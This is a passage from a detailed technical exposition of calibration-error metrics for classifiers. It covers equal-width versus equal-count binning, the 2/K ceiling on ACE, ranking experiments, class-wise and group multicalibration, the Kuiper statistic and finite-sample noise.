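Ten equal-width bins separate the three confidences, and the ECE is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is also the true L1 error. Ten equal-count bins hold 100 answers each, so the lowest bin contains all the answers at 0.3 and 0.7. Its mean confidence is 0.5 and 50 of its 100 answers are right, so its gap is zero. The other nine bins hold the answers at 0.99. If each contains one of the nine wrong answers, their gaps are also zero, and the whole score is zero. The answers at 0.99 are tied, so they could be divided among the bins differently, and if all nine wrong answers fell into the same bin, the score would be 0.016. Either way, the 100 badly calibrated answers contribute nothing to the score. A user who accepts answers with a confidence above 0.5 would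 accept the group that is right 40% of the time and reject the group that is right 60% of the time.

Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges can become excessively large where output is sparse, and write that it may be better to compare only predictions that are close together, even if the estimate is noisier. One proposal of this kind, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* calls region-balanced ECE, averages the gaps of all bins that contain some minimum number of predictions, giving each bin the same weight. With ten equal-width bins and a minimum of 50, it would be 0.2 for the second example, the average of 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The nine hundred answers at 0.99 then get the same weight as the fifty at 0.3, so the score no longer estimates the average gap over the population.

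Equal-count bins do not reduce the weight of crowded confidence ranges in ECE, because each prediction has a weight of 1/n under either binning scheme. In the second example, the answers at 0.99 make up 90% of the total weight whether they fill one bin or nine. *Socrates Loss* (2026) makes a common mistake in presenting equal-count bins as a remedy for the tendency of well-filled bins to dominate ECE. These bins divide the crowded part of the range more finely, which reduces cancellation there, and the sparse part more coarsely.

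Adaptive bins also make it harder to compare models bin by bin. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that their edges differ from model to model, so the third bin may cover quite different probabilities for two models. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that equal-count bins have generally given less biased estimates from finite samples than equal-width bins.

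### ACE shrinks as the number of classes grows

The probabilities that a model gives to K classes sum to 1, and each case belongs to exactly one class. These two facts put a ceiling on ACE. The gap in a group can't be larger than the sum of the two numbers that it compares:

|oᵣₖ − pᵣₖ| ≤ oᵣₖ + pᵣₖ

The groups have equal counts, so averaging the right side over the R groups of class k gives the overall frequency of the class plus the mean probability that the model gives it. Over all classes, the frequencies sum to 1 and so do the mean probabilities, which makes 2 in total. Dividing by K gives

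ACE ≤ 2 / K

The same argument applies to SCE.

| Classes | Highest possible ACE |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |

ACE can reach its upper bound of 2/K. Suppose that all K classes are equally common and that a model predicts each class equally often, always with complete certainty and always wrongly. For any class, 1/K of the cases have a probability of 1 and a frequency of 0. The remaining cases have a probability of 0 but include every case that belongs to the class, which is 1/K of the total. If the number of groups, R, is a multiple of K, no group mixes the two kinds of case, and the average gap is 1/K + 1/K for every class. An ACE of 0.002 would therefore be excellent for a classifier with ten classes, but it is the worst possible score for one with 1,000 classes.

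Values from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) notes that the factor 1/K in class-wise scores systematically lowers them as the number of classes grows. Some papers omit this factor. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* describes its class-wise score as an average over classes, but its formula is a sum, which for ImageNet is 1,000 times as large. The sum is at most 2 for any number of classes.

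With many classes, the score has a low ceiling, and its groups are too coarse to separate good models from bad ones below it. On a test set of 25,000 ImageNet pictures with 25 in each class, 15 equal-count groups hold about 1,667 pictures each. The highest group for a class can hold all 25 pictures of that class and all the confident predictions for it, along with more than 1,600 other pictures. If the model is overconfident when it gives the class 0.9 and underconfident when it gives it 0.2, the errors can cancel within the group. The other 14 groups contain only tiny probabilities. Nixon and colleagues describe this as a very inefficient use of bins, in which tiny predictions can "wash out" the score.

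Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) avoids this problem by discarding every probability below a threshold ε, such as 0.01 or 0.001, before forming the equal-count groups. The formula is the same as for ACE. Since the 1,000 class probabilities for a picture sum to 1, at most 99 of them can exceed 0.01, and for a confident model usually only a few do. TACE does not have the 2/K ceiling because it averages over only the retained predictions. For the model that is always certain and always wrong, thresholding leaves only the probabilities of 1. The classes given those probabilities are never correct, so TACE is 1 for any number of classes.

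Discarding small probabilities can hide calibration errors. If a model gives a disease a probability of 0.005 in patients who have it 5% of the time, that gap disappears from the score. Nixon and colleagues observe that the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 can matter more than the difference between 0.300 and 0.301, for example when predicting a rare disease. TACE also depends on ε, so a value reported without its threshold is hard to interpret. For a model that has almost memorized its data, few predictions remain between the extremes. On the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the lower edge of the lowest TACE group was often above 0.99.

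*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* says that Nixon and colleagues advise using ACE in general and TACE above 100 classes. Their preprint recommends class-by-class scoring, equal-count groups and squared gaps, but gives no such cutoff. The arithmetic above suggests that the difficulty starts well before 100 classes, when a single class makes up a smaller share of the cases than one group does. With 15 groups, this happens at 16 equally common classes.

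ACE's equal-count bins give it one advantage over SCE. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) shows how to get a nearly perfect class-wise score with equal-width bins without improving the model at all. Dividing the model's raw scores by a very large number makes every probability almost exactly 1/K, so all predictions fall into one bin. If the classes are equally common, the frequency in that bin is also 1/K. For example, with ten classes and 15 equal-width bins, a classifier that always chooses correctly has an SCE of about 0 after the division, although its confidence is 0.1 and its accuracy is 100%, which makes its top-label ECE 0.9. ACE can still detect this miscalibration because the division usually preserves small differences between pictures. If the pictures of cats still have the highest probabilities for "cat", ten equal-count groups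 put them together in the top group, with a gap of 0.9. The other nine groups have gaps of 0.1, so the ACE is 0.18, close to the maximum of 0.2.

### How much the choice of score changes a ranking

Nixon and colleagues could not know the true calibration error of a real network, so they tested whether different scores ranked the same methods in the same order. They varied five choices: equal-width or equal-count bins, the top label or all classes, pooled predictions or a separate calculation for each class, a threshold of 0 or 0.01, and absolute or squared gaps. The 32 resulting scores include ECE, SCE, ACE, TACE and RMS calibration error.

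They applied the 32 scores to eight recalibration methods for one network, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Vector and matrix scaling fit more numbers. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the frequency that its bin had on held-out data, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. These are the ranks of the eight methods under six of the scores, where 1 is the best calibrated:

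| Recalibration method | ECE | Top-label, equal-count, absolute gaps | RMS | SCE | ACE | TACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to ECE | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Matrix scaling | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Neural network scaling | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
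| Histogram binning, bootstrapped | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Histogram binning for each class | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Temperature scaling, which is popular largely because of its low ECE, ranks first by ECE but seventh by TACE. Histogram binning for each class ranks first by all three class-wise scores in the table but last by RMS calibration error. Six of the eight methods rank first by at least one of the 32 scores.

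How much the choice of bins affects the ranking depends on the other choices. The SCE and ACE rankings differ only in that the two versions of temperature scaling swap places. Among the top-label scores, changing from equal-width to equal-count bins moves temperature scaling from first to fifth. The rankings differ more between top-label and class-wise scores, which is unsurprising because they measure different quantities.

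A second experiment tested whether the ranking of the methods survives a change in the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues calculated each score with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and compared the resulting rankings by their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages for scores with each property were:

| Choice | Rank correlation across numbers of bins |
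|---|---|
| Equal-count bins / equal-width bins | 0.59 / 0.37 |
| All classes / top label only | 0.60 / 0.36 |
| Separate for each class / pooled | 0.55 / 0.41 |
| Threshold / no threshold | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Absolute gaps / squared gaps | 0.54 / 0.43 |

This is the main evidence for the paper's recommendation of equal-count bins. But at 0.59, changing the number of bins reorders much of the list. Scoring all classes instead of only the top label made the rankings more stable by about the same amount. The last row is evidence against squared gaps, which the paper recommends for other reasons.

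Those grounds come from a third experiment. For each of three data sets, Nixon and colleagues trained ten models with the same architecture and measured how similarly different scores ranked them. Scores with equal-count bins agreed with one another less than scores with equal-width bins did, with average correlations of 0.51 against 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.21 against 0.29 on the clothing pictures, and 0.12 against 0.16 on MNIST. Scores with squared gaps agreed more than those with absolute gaps on CIFAR-10 (0.60 against 0.43) and on the clothing pictures, but less on MNIST (0.19 against 0.35).

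The paper's printed formula for rank correlation omits the square on the rank differences. With eight methods, the printed version could not give a value below 0.62, so the reported figures must come from the standard formula.

A score can be steady and agree with other scores without being close to the true error, since scores can agree because they share a fault. Nixon and colleagues found an example when they fitted a network's temperature to each of the 32 scores in turn. On CIFAR-10, the average ECE afterwards was 0.0097 for temperatures fitted to scores with equal-width bins and 0.0175 for those fitted to scores with equal-count bins, but the RMS calibration errors of the two groups were almost the same, at 0.0035 and 0.0034. ECE was lower for the first group because it also uses equal-width bins.

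A much larger comparison was less favorable to ACE. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculated calibration scores for 6,466 small network architectures trained on several data sets. Most scores ranked the networks similarly, including ECE, the Brier score and a top-label score with equal-count bins. The class-wise scores agreed less well with the others. The class-wise score with equal-count bins, which is ACE under another name, even correlated negatively with them on a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes. Tao and colleagues concluded that it may not be reliable. They suspect that its bins cover too broad a range of uncertain predictions and that it gives too much weight to low-ranked classes. The effect faded on data sets with fewer classes.

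The group sizes support their explanation. Each of the 120 classes makes up less than 1% of the pictures, while each of the 15 groups holds almost 7%. But the negative correlation alone would not prove that ACE is wrong, because ECE covers one probability per picture and ACE covers 120, so a network could be well calibrated by one measure and poorly by the other.

### One name for several scores

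Nixon and colleagues' ACE uses equal-count bins and is calculated for every class. Later papers often keep the name but drop the calculation for every class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* and similar papers follow the original, as do *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) and *HypeLoRA* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models. By contrast, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses "ACE" for a top-label score, calculated from 20 equal-count bins of a language model's confidence in its answer and whether the answer was correct. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also applies the name to confidence in an answer, and reports this score rather than ECE.

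A medical task may be a single yes-or-no question, with no other classes to average over. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses the name "adaptive calibration error" for a score on such a task. It weights each X-ray so that the test set resembles a different population of patients, and each bin holds an equal share of the total weight instead of an equal number of images.

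The names AdaECE and Adaptive-ECE have a more consistent meaning. *Socrates Loss* defines AdaECE as top-label ECE with equal-count bins and credits it to a 2020 paper by Mukhoti and others. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) likewise lists Adaptive-ECE separately from its class-wise score.

| Score | Probabilities it covers | Bins | Gaps | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
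| ECE | Chosen class | Equal-width | Absolute | ECE-EW, confidence-ECE |
| Top-label score with equal-count bins | Chosen class | Equal-count | Absolute | AdaECE, Adaptive-ECE, ECE-EM, often ACE |
| RMS calibration error | Chosen class | Equal-count | Squared | RMSCE, L2-ECE |
| SCE | Every class | Equal-width | Absolute | Class-wise ECE, macro subset ECE |
| ACE | Every class | Equal-count | Absolute | Class-wise equal-mass error |
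| TACE | Every class, above a threshold | Equal-count | Absolute | None in common use |

The literature uses these names less consistently than the table suggests. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* defines ACE over all classes and gives ECE-EM as another name for it. Tao and colleagues use a nearly identical label for the top-label version. MCE can mean either maximum calibration error or marginal calibration error, a family of class-wise scores that includes SCE.

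Some definitions are also wrong if taken literally. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes the bins of SCE as containing the cases "of the jth class". If that meant the cases whose true label is j, the observed frequency would be 1 in every bin. For each class j, every case has to be binned by the probability the model gives to that class.

ECE and its equal-count version sometimes give nearly the same score. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, report "ACE" and ECE for seven language models under three kinds of instructions. The two scores agree to three decimal places in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and instructions, and differ by at most 0.002 in the rest. The models were overconfident throughout, which probably explains the match, since gaps of the same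 sign do not cancel under either set of bins.

After recalibration, the gaps no longer all have the same sign, and the two scores can differ more. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports both for four image classifiers. Before recalibration, they differ by at most 0.09 percentage points. After histogram binning for each class, one of the classifiers, a Vision Transformer, has an ECE of 4.59% and an "ACE" of 7.07%.

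Readers can often use the 2/K ceiling to tell which version of ACE a paper used. The "ACE" of another of these four classifiers is 10.78% before recalibration. ACE over all classes can't be that high with more than 18 classes, so in a paper about classifiers with many classes the figure is almost certainly a top-label score. A value below the ceiling could come from either version, so the reader then needs to check whether the formula has a sum over classes.

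## Calibration within classes and groups

A model can have a calibration gap of zero at every predicted probability and still be miscalibrated for a class or a group of people. Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 patients a 70% risk of a complication, and half of them are under 65 and half are older. The complication occurs in 300 of the 500 younger patients (60%) and in 400 of the 500 older ones (80%). Overall, 700 of the 1,000 patients have it, as predicted, so r(0.7) and the true calibration error are both zero. But the gap is −0.1 for the younger patients and +0.1 for the older ones.

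These gaps cancel as they would inside a bin, but finer bins can't separate them, because all the patients have the same predicted probability. To find the error, the hospital needs other information about the patients, in this case their age. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of at least 75% would treat none of the 1,000, although the actual risk for the older half is 80%. Predicting 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.7 would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20.

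### Top-label, class-wise and full-vector calibration

The groups can also be a classifier's own classes. Suppose a model labels 500 pictures "cat" and another 500 "dog", always with a confidence of 0.7, and 60% of the "cat" labels and 80% of the "dog" labels are right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its top-label calibration error is zero. But it gave "cat" a probability of 0.7 for the first 500 pictures, 300 of which show cats, and 0.3 for the other 500, 100 of which show cats. Its probabilities for "cat" are 0.1 too high for both sets of pictures, and they add up to 500 expected cats when there are 400.

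Three definitions of multiclass calibration differ in which cases they compare. Here L is the true class, Zₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and C is the model's confidence, the largest of these probabilities.

| Calibration | Requirement | Cases compared |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label | P(L = chosen class \| C) = C | Same confidence |
| Class-wise | P(L = k \| Zₖ) = Zₖ for every class k | Same probability for class k |
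| Full-vector | P(L = k \| Z₁, …, Z_K) = Zₖ for every class k | Same probabilities for all classes |

Papers also call class-wise calibration "marginal", and full-vector calibration "canonical" or "joint". The SCE and ACE scores are binned L1 estimates of class-wise error that give every class the same weight. Kumar and colleagues define an L2 version that allows unequal weights wₖ:

class-wise L2 error = √( Σₖ wₖ E[(P(L = k | Zₖ) − Zₖ)²] )

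A hospital could use a larger weight for an aggressive cancer than for a harmless condition.

To study how much a top-label score leaves out, Nixon and colleagues trained simple classifiers of handwritten digits at 40 levels of label noise, assigning increasing shares of the training labels at random. As the noise increased, the models became less confident, and a growing share of the sizeable probabilities belonged to classes the models had not chosen.

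Class-wise calibration covers all the probabilities, but one class at a time. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, construct a case in which this is not enough. There are four classes, here called A to D, and two equally common kinds of input:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, predicted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
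| First kind, true frequency | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second kind, predicted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Second kind, true frequency | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The model always gives class A a probability of 0.25, and A occurs in 25% of cases, the average of its rates for the two kinds of input, 37.5% and 12.5%. The same is true of B, and the predictions for C and D are exactly right, so the class-wise error is zero. The top-label error is also zero, because the model's top prediction always has a confidence of 0.40 and is right 40% of the time. But the four probabilities together identify the kind of input, and for each kind the probabilities of A and B are wrong by 0.125.

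The error is larger for someone who already knows that the answer is A or B. Futami and colleagues consider classes that form a tree, such as families of diseases and the diseases within each family. If A and B are the two diseases of one family, the model's probabilities imply that a patient with one of them is equally likely to have either. But 75% of such patients have A among the first kind of input, and 25% among the second. A doctor who has established the family by another test would get no help from the model in choosing between A and B.

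Nixon and colleagues write that with infinite data and infinitely many bins, SCE is zero if and only if the model is calibrated. This is true for class-wise calibration, which is how they define "calibrated", but not for full-vector calibration, as the table shows.

Full-vector calibration implies both class-wise and top-label calibration. If the probabilities are right for each full vector of predictions, they stay right when one pools all the vectors with the same Zₖ or the same confidence. Class-wise calibration is usually more demanding than top-label calibration, but it does not imply it. Suppose a model gives four classes the probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 for half of its cases and 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 and 0 for the rest. The true frequencies are 0.40, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25 in the first half and 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0 in the second. Each class is calibrated, because the errors for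 the first two classes cancel between the halves. But in the first half the model chooses the first class with a confidence of 0.30 and is right 40% of the time. A class-wise score can therefore complement a top-label score but not replace it.

Full-vector calibration would make both unnecessary if it were practical to check. Futami and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, without further assumptions, the number of samples needed to test it grows exponentially with the number of classes. Even if a model rounded all its probabilities to tenths, there would be 66 possible prediction vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten.

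### The class-conditional experiment

Nixon and colleagues tested whether errors like those for "cat" and "dog" occur in practice. They recalibrated image classifiers with histogram binning, once with all classes pooled and once separately for each class. They then calculated the ordinary ECE and a class-conditional ECE. Both are top-label scores, but the class-conditional ECE is calculated separately for the pictures that received each label and then averaged over labels.

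| Data set and score | Uncalibrated | Histogram binning | Histogram binning for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.0245 | 0.0070 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional ECE | 0.0301 | 0.0212 | 0.0189 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.0669 | 0.0147 | 0.0831 |
| ImageNet, class-conditional ECE | 0.2237 | 0.1810 | 0.1561 |

After pooled histogram binning, the class-conditional score is three times the ordinary score on CIFAR-10 and twelve times on ImageNet. Nixon and colleagues explain that histogram binning directly optimizes a form of the quantity that ECE measures, so ECE makes it look better calibrated than it is. A pooled method can make each confidence level correct on average over the classes while leaving it too high for some classes and too low for others.

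The ImageNet figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a classifier predicts each label about 50 times on average, and these predictions are then split among ten bins. Suppose that for each label 22 predictions have a confidence near 0.97 and the other 28 are spread evenly over the seven bins from 0.2 to 0.9. A perfectly calibrated model would then have a class-conditional ECE of about 0.12 by chance alone. If half of the images were used to fit the recalibration, only 25 per class would be left and the ECE from chance would be about 0.17, nearly all of the reported 0.1810. The same noise would add less than 0.004 to an ordinary ECE over all 50,000 images.

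Noise of this size also hides improvement, so histogram binning may have removed more of the real error within classes than the fall from 0.2237 to 0.1810 suggests. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and a similar rough calculation gives a noise level of about 0.01, about half the reported 0.0212. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a pooled score can miss errors within classes, but not of how large those errors are.

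Correcting each class separately raised the ordinary ECE on ImageNet to 0.0831 (last column of the table), which is worse than no recalibration. This is probably because each class had too few held-out images to estimate the accuracy of its bins.

### Groups and multicalibration

A class is something the model predicts, while a group is defined by what is known about the case beforehand, such as a patient's age. A model is calibrated within a group g if

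E[Y | Z, case in g] = Z

so that the calibration gap within the group, r_g(Z) = E[Y | Z, case in g] − Z, is zero at every predicted probability.

Multicalibration requires this for every group in a chosen collection at once. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Multicalibration* as a protection against discrimination. Their collection contains every group that a specified class of computations can identify. The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, as a person over 65 and as a woman over 65. The preprint, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), proves that an approximately multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

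*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures departures from multicalibration by the largest error in any group, where each group's error counts in proportion to its size:

multicalibration error = max over g of P(g) × E[|r_g(Z)| | case in g]

P(g) is the group's share of the population. Each group in the hospital example makes up half of the patients and has an average gap size of 0.1, so the multicalibration error is 0.05. A group with 1% of the patients and the same average gap size would contribute only 0.001.

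### The Kuiper statistic

Bins are a particular problem for groups, since each group has fewer cases to fill them. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins with a cumulative score, the Kuiper statistic, named after a 1962 test by Nicolaas Kuiper. The analyst sorts the n cases by predicted probability and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and prediction:

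Cⱼ = (1/n) × [(Y₁ − Z₁) + (Y₂ − Z₂) + … + (Yⱼ − Zⱼ)], with C₀ = 0

The Kuiper statistic D is the highest value of this total minus the lowest. The total falls where predictions are too high and rises where they are too low. D therefore equals the largest absolute sum of differences over any interval of predicted probabilities, and is therefore the sample version of the cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues.

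For the 1,000 answers with confidences of 0.52 and 0.58, the total falls to −0.234 over the wrong answers and then rises to −0.003 over the right ones, so D is 0.234.

The noise in D is easy to predict. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the running total is a random walk with no drift, and its final value has a standard deviation of

σ = √( Σ Zᵢ(1 − Zᵢ) ) / n

The expected value of D for a calibrated model is then about 1.6σ, or 0.025 for the 1,000 answers. The observed value, 0.234, is more than nine times as large.

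Guy and colleagues argue that binned scores always trade statistical confidence against the ability to resolve variation in the gap, and that the Kuiper statistic D makes no such explicit trade-off. But opposite gaps still cancel in D if they alternate quickly. When the gap flips between +0.2 and −0.2 through 100 full cycles, as in Chatterjee and Barber's example, the running total never moves more than 0.001 before it turns back, so D is 0.001 even with unlimited data, while the true L1 error is 0.2. D is easier to estimate than the L1 error partly because it misses gaps that alternate this quickly.

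### A group score and its noise

Guy and colleagues, who work at Meta, turn the Kuiper statistic into a measure of multicalibration. They calculate Dₖ and σₖ for each group k, number the whole population as group 0, and report

M = max over k of Dₖ × σ₀ / σₖ

A group's σₖ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so the factor σ₀/σₖ is about the square root of the group's share of the cases. The factor is 1 for the whole population.

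They tested the score on survey data from 134,094 Californian households, reserving a quarter for testing. A boosted decision tree model predicted from eleven characteristics whether a household had a tablet computer. They created up to 1,000 groups by choosing a characteristic at random, keeping the households on one side of its median, and repeating this until the next split would leave too few households (ten, in their experiments). They then recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which does not use the groups.

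| Score on the test set | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Kuiper statistic | 0.05665 | 0.003738 |
| Its expected value for a calibrated model | 0.004970 | 0.004530 |
| Group score M | 0.05665 | 0.01738 |
| Largest Kuiper statistic of any group, unweighted | 0.4069 | 0.5347 |
| Its expected value for a calibrated model | 0.2041 | 0.1862 |

Recalibration cut the overall statistic by a factor of 15, to less than its expected noise, but cut the group score only by a factor of about three. The remaining group score of 0.01738 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it puts the worst group about six of its own standard deviations from zero, while the worst of 1,000 independent, perfectly calibrated groups would typically be a little under four away. This comparison is rough for the smallest groups, where the random-walk approximation is poor.

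The unweighted maximum worsened from 0.4069 to 0.5347 after recalibration, while every other score improved. The smallest groups caused this. In a group of ten households with predictions near 0.5, σ is 0.16, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a Kuiper statistic of about 0.25. With hundreds of small groups, the maximum comes from whichever group deviates most by chance. Guy and colleagues call the unweighted version "completely useless" after repeating the comparison for 72 combinations of data, models and recalibration methods.

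The choice of weight decides which groups can be seen at all. Take a group with 1% of the test cases and a constant gap of 0.1, in a test set where the overall statistic has an expected noise of 0.0045, as in the Californian data:

| Weight | Contribution of the group's real error | Noise from a calibrated group of that size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Square root of the group's share (score M) | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
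| The group's share (multicalibration error) | 0.001 | 0.00045 |

A group that makes up 1% of the population and has a real calibration error of 0.1 can be missed if groups are unweighted, because chance errors in even smaller groups exceed 0.1. If errors are weighted by each group's share of the population, this group contributes only 0.001, which is smaller than the noise for the whole population. Weighting by the square root of the share gives all groups about the same noise, so a group stands out only if its error is large compared with what chance would produce at its size.

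Guy and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this weight. When the model is badly calibrated overall, M reflects the overall error and hides errors within groups. Before recalibration, M equaled the overall statistic, 0.05665. A group with 1% of the households could have had a gap of 0.5 without changing M, because its weighted contribution would have been 0.05. An analyst who cares about a particular small group should therefore also report that group's Dₖ next to its expected noise.

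### Which groups to check, and how many cases they need

Analysts can list the groups in advance or search for them. If people who know the subject make the list, each group will mean something. A search can find groups that no one would have thought of, but some of them may be useless in practice. When Guy and colleagues repeated their test on Orange County alone, with 233 characteristics, the worst group after recalibration was defined by language, the sexes of the householders, whether survey staff had filled in the answer about a telephone, and two sets of survey weights.

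Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, argue that auditors should search for miscalibrated groups rather than check a fixed list, because a list covers only the groups on it and choosing the groups can itself bias the result. They audited three leading skin-cancer classifiers with a test that Feng and others devised in 2023. The test uses part of the data to train helper models that predict, from each patient's characteristics, where the classifier's risk estimates are wrong by more than a set tolerance. It then checks on the rest of the data whether the errors occur there. If they do, at least one group is miscalibrated, and plots of which characteristics matter most suggest which group it is. The test can only find groups that the helper models learn to recognize, so a negative result does not prove that every group is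 well calibrated.

The number of groups an analyst can check depends on the number of cases in each. Estimating the observed frequency in one bin to within 0.1, at two standard errors, takes up to 100 cases. Ten well-filled bins therefore take about 1,000 cases per group, or about 4,000 for estimates to within 0.05. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 groups, which would need about 60,000 cases for estimates to within 0.1. Checking only the mean gap of each group would take about 6,000.

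The number of groups matters less than their size. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) bounds the error in estimating a binned multicalibration score when some labels are missing. With n cases, the bound is of the order of √(log(2 × groups × bins) / n). With ten bins, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises this by only about 37%. But the score, like the multicalibration error above, weights each group by its share of the data. The bound is mild because a small group's gap hardly affects the score, and that gap remains just as hard to measure.

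Building a multicalibrated predictor takes more data than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that for a fixed set of groups, the number of samples needed grows as ε⁻², where ε is the largest error allowed. Ordinary calibration has the same rate, and a model can achieve it by always predicting the overall frequency. If the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, the rate is ε⁻³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes 100 samples in the fixed case and 1,000 in the growing case. The sample bound for the original 2018 algorithm grows as ε⁻⁷, which gives 10 million samples at the same error, and it assumes that every group has some minimum share of the population. Even a fixed set of groups can require many samples, because the simple method predicts the mean for every combination of memberships, and ten overlapping groups can have 1,024 combinations.

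Medical data sets are often far smaller than this. One of the two that Dominique and colleagues used has 603 images, 95 of which show melanoma. It contained so few patients with the three darkest of the six skin types that they evaluated only the two lightest. Searching through all subgroups does not solve this problem, because a search covers only the groups that appear in the data.

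## Why a binned score is wrong on a finite test set

With unlimited data, a binned score can only be too low, because opposite gaps cancel within a bin. A finite test set adds an upward error. The observed frequency in a bin depends partly on chance, so it usually differs from the true frequency even when the model is perfectly calibrated. These differences are positive about as often as negative, but the score takes absolute values or squares before averaging over bins, so they add to the measured miscalibration instead of canceling.

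For a squared score with bins fixed in advance, the two errors separate exactly:

average squared score = E[r(Z)²] − (average variance of the gap within bins) + sampling noise

Using more bins reduces the variance within each bin but increases the noise. A score can therefore be above or below the true error, or match it by chance.

### Noise in a score with absolute gaps

Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of m predictions that are all close to p. The number of events in the bin follows a binomial distribution, so the observed frequency has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). Unless m is small, its distribution is close to a normal curve, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Hence

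average size of the gap ≈ √( 2p(1 − p) / (πm) )

If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence near 0.8, its accuracy on them has a standard deviation of 0.04 and differs from 0.8 by 0.032 on average. The model would typically get about 77 or 83 of these answers right instead of 80.

With B equal-count bins, each bin holds n/B of the n test cases, and the whole score is the average of the B gaps. For a calibrated model whose predictions are all near 0.8, this gives about 0.32 × √(B/n):

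| Test cases | 1 bin | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.032 |

The true calibration error is zero in every cell. Cutting the noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many test cases. Going from 10 bins to 100 cancels the benefit of a tenfold larger test set. The normal approximation is accurate even for small bins. For 100 cases in ten bins, the exact binomial figure is 0.097. With one case per bin, the score is the average distance between the prediction and the outcome, or 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

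The noise also depends on the predictions, because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5 and shrinks toward 0 and 1. With 100 cases per bin, a calibrated model that always reports about 0.6 would have an average score of 0.039, and one that always reports about 0.99 would have 0.007. The more confident model looks about five times better calibrated, although neither has any calibration error.

ACE has the same kind of noise in every class. Since p(1 − p) is at most p, and the probabilities given to K classes average 1/K, the ACE of a perfectly calibrated model with R groups is on average at most √(R/(nK)). For 10 classes, 15 groups and 10,000 images, this limit is 0.012. For 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, it is 0.00055, which is more than a quarter of the highest ACE possible with 1,000 classes. Confident models have less noise than the limit, because it is calculated as if each class got the same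 probability in every group.

### Noise in a squared score

The squared version needs no normal approximation. In a calibrated bin, the average squared gap is the variance of the observed frequency, p(1 − p)/m. The bin's weight in the score is m/n, and the product is p(1 − p)/n. The size of the bin has dropped out, so a bin with 10 cases adds as much noise as a bin with 10,000. Over B bins with predictions near p, the total is

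average squared score ≈ B × p(1 − p) / n

For p = 0.8, ten bins and 1,000 cases, this is 0.0016. Its square root, the L2 score, is 0.04, about 25% higher than the L1 score of 0.032 for the same bins.

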